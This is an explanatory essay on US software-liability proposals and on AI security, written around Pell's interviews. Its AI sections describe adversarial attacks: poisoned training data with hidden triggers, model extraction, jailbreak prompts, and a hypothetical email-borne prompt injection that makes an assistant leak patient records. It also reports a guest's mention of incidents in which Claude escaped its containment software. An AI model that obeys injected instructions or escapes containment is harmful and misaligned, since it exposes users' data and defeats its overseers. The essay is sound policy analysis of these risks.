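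The last theft depends on a fault that appears only when the software imports a calendar in a rare format during a backup. The company had used a program to check its code for errors, tested whether random data would break the software, and kept a record of every third-party component. These precautions didn't reveal the fault, but because the company took them, the safe harbor protects it and the clinic bears its own loss. Without them, the clinic could have sued over the design, though it might have struggled to show that a cheap alternative existed.

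The password link also shows that the proposal is unclear about which flaws the safe harbor covers. Suppose the company had followed every approved practice and still released the software with links that never expired. Dempsey describes the safe harbor as covering hard-to-detect flaws, so the company would presumably be liable, because any careful reviewer could have noticed this one. But then the two sides would argue in court about how hard the flaw was to notice, which a safe harbor is supposed to prevent. If the safe harbor instead covered every flaw above the floor, software makers would have more certainty, but the clinic would lose a case it ought to win.

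Pell also asked why Dempsey would allow a claim only when somebody has exploited a flaw and caused damage. Some members of his working group had wanted liability for any flaw. Dempsey feared that people would then search for harmless flaws to sue over, like "patent trolls", but he conceded that the limit was a big gift to industry. In the example, a clinic that discovered the default password before any thief did could not sue.

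Her questions mostly followed the order of Dempsey's paper, and they usefully got him to say where he would still rely on courts. He accepts that judges would have to apply the design-defect test case by case, and says "I see no way around that." His complaint that litigation is slow and expensive therefore also applies to this test, the middle part of his own proposal. How much time and money the proposal saves depends on how many disputes the floor and the safe harbor can settle.

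### Objections

The most serious objection to Dempsey's proposal is that developers may not be able to reliably avoid the mistakes his floor would cover. Pell did not raise it, but Steven Lipner did four months later in *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024), also in Lawfare. Lipner agrees that a default password is easy to leave out, but Dempsey's other examples are harder to avoid. One is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a part of memory than it can hold, and an attacker uses the excess to take control. It belongs to a family of memory errors that accounts for around 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in major products. Engineers have known about these errors for decades and still make them. The tools that search for them miss some and raise many false alarms. Newer programming languages prevent them, but rewriting tens of millions of lines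 of code takes years.

Dempsey shows that the same mistakes recur every year. He takes this to mean that companies are not trying hard enough, while Lipner thinks the mistakes are hard to avoid. Each is probably right about some of the mistakes. Making companies pay for memory errors would give them a reason to switch programming languages sooner, but it would come close to making them insurers of their products, which Dempsey says he does not want. A minimum standard limited to the clear cases would be fair to software makers, but Lipner doubts that it would do much for users, because software could meet it and remain "woefully vulnerable".

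Lipner finds a similar difficulty in the safe harbor. Dempsey wants detailed rules and speaks well of Microsoft's internal guide to secure development. The 2011 version of that guide lists 32 memory errors that programmers must fix, but the list covers one Microsoft tool from 2008 and is little use to a company with other tools. General rules last longer, but somebody has to judge whether each company has applied them properly, and few people have the skill to do that. Lipner would instead extend the government's existing rules for its own suppliers and make companies disclose how they develop software, so that customers could compare them.

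Software companies object to liability altogether. Henry Young of BSA, their trade group, told The Record in *The struggle for software liability* that companies worrying about lawsuits might spend less time on more valuable work. The industry also argues that customers already punish insecure products and can negotiate better terms. Herr answered that the market does not punish bad security, and pointed as proof to some makers of VPNs, which are supposed to give users a secure connection. Few customers have any bargaining power against a software giant either. The companies' better argument is that attackers exploit software flaws deliberately, which is rare with cars or food. Dempsey would presumably reply that a maker should plan for attacks that everyone knows are coming, and his floor consists of flaws that attackers use repeatedly.

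Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, argues that most proposals, including Dempsey's three-part one, define when a maker is liable but neglect what happens next. If the dental company has 5,000 customers, thieves could use its default password against all of them in a weekend, and the damages might be many times what the company is worth. Dempsey's safe harbor would not help, because it does not cover failures to meet the floor, but a cap on damages or compulsory insurance might.

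### What practitioners mean by security by design

Lawfare started its Security by Design project in August 2023. It disclosed that Google provided the initial funding and said Google had no editorial control. One of the project's first questions was whether "security by design" had a useful definition. The answer matters for liability because a court cannot reward a company for practising security by design unless people agree on what it is.

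For *"Security by Design" in Practice* (2024), Lostri and Justin Sherman, who runs a technology research firm, collected definitions of security by design from government, industry and academic publications. They then interviewed experts at Google, Microsoft, CISA, the security company CrowdStrike, the industrial manufacturer Schneider Electric and an open-source organisation that did not want to be named. Apple declined to take part. Pell interviewed Lostri and Sherman in August 2024.

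The experts broadly agreed that security by design is a way of working that covers a company's legal and management policies as well as its code. Some companies, for instance, require programmers to get permission before using a language that doesn't prevent memory errors. Beyond that, the experts' answers varied. Google's experts talked about attacking their own products and feeding them random data, while the Schneider Electric expert talked about standards for industrial equipment. Google's experts also stressed the high cost of secure infrastructure, and CISA's replied that small companies could take many cheap measures first.

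The sharpest disagreement was about a second term CISA promotes, "secure by default", which describes products that resist common attacks as soon as the customer starts using them, at no extra charge. Nobody outside CISA saw much difference between this and security by design. In Pell, Lostri and colleagues (2024), *Eugenia Lostri and Justin Sherman on Security by Design in Practice*, Pell asks whether there is any useful distinction, and Sherman answers that he would "just ditch this default concept". Lostri is less sure that this is still possible. Microsoft's experts had also been sceptical, but the company later named both ideas among the three principles of its new security programme.

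The dental software example gives some support to the distinction. A company might write excellent code and still release it with encryption switched off, leaving each clinic to find the setting. Sherman would reasonably call that a design failure, but a separate name helps buyers know what to check.

The interviewees also thought that customers rarely demand security and that companies rush to release products. This supports the administration's view of the market, and it is notable coming from people at Google and Microsoft, whose industry was telling the government that the market worked. However, the sample is small and includes no start-ups, even though some of the experts thought that less mature companies caused most of the problems.

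Near the end, Pell raised the 2023 break-in at Microsoft. Hackers whom investigators linked to China obtained a digital key Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. Pell pointed out that Microsoft still could not say publicly how the hackers got the key. A federal review board blamed a series of avoidable errors and a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. Microsoft disputed the description of its culture but began to assess employees on security.

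This complicates the case for a safe harbor. Microsoft had one of the most detailed secure-development processes in the industry, the same one Dempsey had praised, and it did not prevent the errors. The comparison is imperfect because protecting a key is partly about running a service rather than writing software. Still, it suggests that a regulator would need to check what a company does in practice, since a good written process is weak evidence by itself.

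### The project's review and US policy in 2026

By June 2025 the project had produced 19 papers and articles and three podcasts, according to *The Security by Design Project* (Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, 2025). Pell hosted at least two of the podcasts. The same three writers published a longer assessment that September, *Security by Design in Perspective* (2025). They describe several competing models of liability without settling on one, say that security remains difficult to measure, and leave open how to give companies the right incentives and how much insecurity the public will tolerate. Omid Ghaffari-Tabrizi works on federal policy at Google, which still funds Lawfare. This connection is a reason to read the paper's treatment of liability with some care, though many writers without one are also undecided.

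The government had meanwhile changed direction. In late 2024, White House staff were still consulting lawyers and companies and expected to do so until March 2025. Dempsey told The Record, "Nothing's going to happen in a few years." President Trump took office before the consultation was due to end, and Congress never passed the legislation the 2023 strategy required.

The Trump administration released its own strategy, seven pages long, on 6 March 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says it departs from several parts of the 2023 strategy, including the attempt to shift liability toward software developers. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) mentions liability once, in a promise to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability" and align regulations better. It does not explain whose liability it means, but the rest of the sentence suggests that the aim is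 probably to protect companies from lawsuits rather than expose them to more. The Congressional Research Service also says, in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy*, that the earlier strategy sought companies' help in building safer products, while the new one suggests that they will act against hackers directly.

Lipner's alternative has also become weaker. It relied on what the government requires of its own software suppliers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) reports that the administration has reversed a Biden-era plan to make those requirements stricter. For now, the dental clinics would probably bear the cost of all three thefts, including the one that began with a default password.

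## Security flaws in AI systems, from the 2023 interview to 2026

In a 57-minute podcast released on 3 May 2023, Pell interviewed Dempsey and Jonathan Spring, a cybersecurity specialist at CISA, about attacks on AI systems. Eight months later, she questioned Dempsey about software liability, but his proposal on that subject fits AI systems less easily than ordinary software. The 2023 podcast appears to be the only interview she did for Lawfare that was mainly about AI. Lawfare's summary, *Jim Dempsey and Jonathan Spring on Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), says they discussed how attackers can exploit AI systems, how the flaws compare with those in ordinary software, and why some obstacles to better security may be social. It suggests that policymakers may be neglecting the danger, but it attributes no opinion to Pell.

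Dempsey and Spring had helped to organise the workshop behind a report from the previous month, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023). Research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held the workshop in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared. The participants were company security staff, academics, lawyers and government officials. Seventeen people, including employees of Microsoft, NVIDIA and DeepMind, wrote up the results. Most participants supported the 11 recommendations, though individual authors do not necessarily endorse each one. The report records informed opinion from 2022 and contains no new experiments.

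### How attackers exploit a trained model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make AI systems err or leak information, and of defences against them. Many of the attacks use misleading inputs. For example, an attacker can change a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image-recognition model gives the wrong answer. Researchers have misled voice-recognition systems in a similar way. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users were also working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety rules.

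An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from. The model may then become unreliable in general, or behave normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The best-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive language from its users in 2016.

Other attacks extract information. An attacker who asks a model many questions and studies the answers may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct some of that data. The same method can produce a rough copy of the model. Researchers showed that a sender could copy a spam filter sold by Proofpoint this way and use the copy to practise getting emails past the filter.

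In 2022 there was little evidence that criminals were doing any of this. Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the US national vulnerability database that concerned a machine-learning model, the Proofpoint one. MITRE had collected 15 cases of attacks on AI, but only Tay resembled a real attack of a type that researchers study. Companies had good reasons to keep quiet about such incidents, so the true number was probably much higher, though nobody knew how much higher.

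### Why repair is difficult

The usual definition of a vulnerability covers flaws in AI well enough. The workshop participants also thought that existing methods of cataloguing, scoring and disclosing flaws could handle many of them, and saw no need for a separate system. Much of an AI product is ordinary software, and engineers can often fix flaws in the code around the model in familiar ways, such as filtering what users send.

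Flaws inside the model are harder to fix than flaws in an ordinary program, where an engineer can find the faulty lines, change them and send out an update. A trained model's behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training, and there is usually no faulty line to find. The developer may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive, make it worse at its normal work and introduce new flaws. Sometimes retraining does not remove the original flaw. Developers also cannot easily prevent these flaws, because many depend on the particular training data and nobody can test every possible input.

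A fix for one version of a model may also fail on the next. Some companies retrain their models continually, and others put slightly different versions on many devices. People may even disagree about whether there is a flaw. Someone who wears sunglasses to defeat a facial-recognition camera is doing roughly what an attacker does, but few people would call that an attack.

Musser and colleagues therefore expected companies to leave AI systems with known flaws in use and try to limit the damage. This makes it harder to decide when to publicise a flaw, because researchers normally keep flaws secret until the maker has a patch. Participants at the workshop did not settle what to do when there is no patch. One thought this was a reason for more secrecy, while another thought users should be told so that they could protect themselves.

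In their StingRay work, Pell and Soghoian argued against secrecy partly because openness could lead to the phone networks being fixed. That argument is weaker for an AI model that nobody knows how to fix. The case for openness then depends more on whether users can act on the information, such as by keeping the model away from sensitive records.

### The social obstacles

AI developers have other goals that compete with security. Researchers and companies get credit for small improvements in a model's performance, and by some counts adversarial machine learning made up less than 1 per cent of academic AI research. Much of that work assumed attackers had unrealistic abilities, such as changing individual pixels in an image before the model received it. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while "adding defenses can take hundreds."

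Companies also had little reason to look for flaws. A flaw in an AI system attracts more attention than an ordinary one, so some companies might prefer not to know about theirs. Their security teams often lacked the training to recognise an attack, and companies had no trusted place to compare what they had seen. The recommendations were therefore for companies to share information and involve security specialists from the start of a project, for agencies to say how existing rules apply to AI, and for the government to fund open-source security tools and provide tests that developers could run on their models.

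Musser and colleagues say that the problems "may be as much social as they are technological." This is persuasive about neglect but less so about the flaws themselves, because Musser and colleagues also report that researchers did not know how far any general defence against several kinds of attack was possible. Better incentives would get more people working on such a defence, but one may not be possible.

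### What had changed by 2026

In 2022 people typically worried that a model would give a wrong answer. By 2026 many models were agents that could browse the web, write code and send messages, so they could also act on their errors. People had also built many products on a few large models.

In August 2026, as guest host of a Brookings podcast, Pell asked how AI affects the risks that organisations face (Pell, Burley and Siers, 2026, *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk*). The opinions are her guests'. Rhea Siers, a former intelligence official, warned that a single flaw in a leading model could cause failures around the world. Diana Burley of Brookings compared the situation to the early app stores, where a trusted platform could still carry unsafe apps. A company may have vetted the underlying model but know little about the product that somebody else built on it.

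Siers also mentioned recent incidents in which Anthropic's Claude had escaped the software meant to contain it. She described them as failures of that software rather than flaws in the model. If she is right, engineers might prevent a repeat by ordinary means, without retraining the model.

This kind of failure can happen without an attacker, which matters for liability. The 2023 report was about people who manipulate AI systems, and it barely covered systems that cause harm while carrying out a task.

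### Dempsey's liability rule and an AI product

The workshop's participants did not think it was time for a comprehensive law on liability for flaws in AI. Courts had decided almost no cybersecurity cases on their merits, even about ordinary software. But Musser and colleagues suggested that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company whose AI system had flaws that companies "can reasonably anticipate." Dempsey's 2024 proposal, with its list of forbidden mistakes, its design-defect test and its safe harbor, was about software generally. Neither he nor Pell proposed extending his rule to AI, as the discussion below does.

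Suppose the dental software company adds an AI assistant that reads patients' emails, looks up their records and replies. A thief sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward every patient's records to an outside address, and the assistant does it.

The list of forbidden mistakes is supposed to cover flaws that are known and avoidable. The assistant's tendency to follow instructions in an email is well known, but the company may have no reliable way to remove it. It could, however, easily have limited the assistant to one patient's records at a time, or stopped it from sending records to unfamiliar addresses. A fair list for AI would therefore consist mostly of mistakes in how companies use a model, such as giving it access it does not need.

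A few mistakes in building the model could also go on the list. Many programming libraries shrink images with a method that attackers can exploit, although safer methods are easy to use. A company training a model to read dental X-rays could switch to one at almost no cost. If it noticed the problem only after training, it might have to retrain the model, so under the rule, the choice would need to be judged as of the time the company made it.

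The design-defect test is harder to apply. A clinic could argue that the assistant should have asked a receptionist before sending any records. That is a reasonable alternative, though it removes some of the convenience the clinic bought the product for. If the proposed alternative is a safer model that makes more mistakes with appointments, a court would have to decide how much performance a company must give up for security. Musser and colleagues knew of no established way to weigh performance against security.

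The safe harbor would probably protect the dental company if somebody had corrupted the training data before the company bought access to the model, and the fault appeared only in response to a rare phrase. But the clinic might then sue the model's developer, or whoever adapted the model for medical use. Several firms can own different parts of one AI system, so Dempsey's rule would have to define which of them counts as the maker.

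### When AI finds the flaws

AI also changes the safe harbor for ordinary software. Dempsey wanted to protect careful companies from liability for flaws that were hard to detect. AI tools now find many such flaws. In the dental example, ordinary testing missed the calendar fault, but an AI tool might now find it in an afternoon.

If so, the protected category shrinks as the tools improve. A court would have to ask what a careful company could have found when it released the product, and perhaps whether it should have checked again later. A duty to check again seems fair for a large company that still sells the software, but it would be a heavy burden on a small one with many old products.

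Engineers also have to fix the flaws that the tools find, and a company that receives hundreds of reports at once may know about a flaw for months before anyone can deal with it. A safe harbor for these flaws would work better if it required the company to fix the most dangerous ones within a reasonable time.

Dempsey would allow a claim only after an attack had caused damage, so lawsuits need not increase as much as known flaws do. That concession to industry looks more sensible now, although attackers can also use AI tools.

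Flaws in trained models are often easy to find but hard to prevent. Almost anyone can find a prompt that makes some chatbot misbehave, but its developer may not be able to stop every such prompt from working. A safe harbor based on how hard a flaw is to find therefore gives the developer little protection, even if it has done everything it reasonably could.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft had one Republican backer as of 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

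Dempsey's rule is mainly for business customers whose software let an attacker in. The SAFE AI Act would protect people who never bought the product, and it does not seem to require an attacker. Suppose the dental company's assistant misreads a patient's email and sends a local pharmacy hundreds of false orders. Dempsey's rule would give the pharmacy no claim, because it bought nothing from the dental company and nobody exploited a flaw, but the draft law apparently could give it one.

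The outcome is less clear for the theft of the patients' records. The patients are third parties, and neither the model's developer nor the dental company intended to send out their records. But the thief did, and the developer would surely argue that the thief was responsible. The draft would also have to specify whether a developer can defend itself by showing that it took care. If it can, courts will need a standard of care for AI models and will again face the question Dempsey asked about software. If it cannot, victims will have a much easier case, but a developer will pay even for failures it could not have prevented. That might be acceptable for the largest companies, which can insure themselves and decide when a model is ready, but it would be harsher on a small developer.

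### Pell's own statements about AI

Pell's clearest public remarks on AI are about the government's use of it. She made them on a March 2026 Brookings podcast, *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?*, recorded after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Pell called the dispute "a terrible way to make public policy." She wanted Congress to set the rules for AI in surveillance and weapons, rather than have a company's chief executive and the defense secretary settle them by fighting over a contract. She also thought the government was punishing Anthropic for negotiating and for speaking publicly.

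She also pointed out that "mass domestic surveillance," the phrase at the centre of the dispute, has no fixed meaning in law. She said that using AI to analyse data bought from brokers alongside other records raises significant privacy concerns, including the risk of identifying people in supposedly anonymous data. This link between data brokers and AI can also be inferred from her earlier work.

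On the legal dispute, Pell recommended a Lawfare article by Alan Rozenshtein and a co-author, which she thought made a compelling case that Anthropic would win. In the rulings so far, a California court found one designation unconstitutional in August, but a federal appeals court upheld another in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

Pell's next relevant article, Brookings' *ICE acquisition of surveillance technologies accelerates the loss of public trust in DHS* (2026), mentions facial recognition among the tools available to immigration agents but does not discuss AI as such. Its main example is again the cell-site simulator. Pell notes that agencies remain free to change the 2015 federal warrant policy, which Congress has still not made law. These remarks and her brief comments with Salgado on messages stored by AI companies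 show a definite interest in AI surveillance, but they contain no detailed proposal. She has said much less about how to regulate AI developers.

Other editors have led Lawfare's regular coverage of that subject. In 2025 it described Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier as its "AI-oriented" senior editors. On *Rational Security*, Anderson, Rozenshtein and Frazier (2025) discussed chip exports, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and a ruling on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Rozenshtein also interviewed the law professor Ashley Deeks about government use of AI in national security for *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). His Lawfare biography now says he works at Anthropic. Lawfare still introduced him as a senior editor in June 2026, some months after he wrote the article that Pell recommended.
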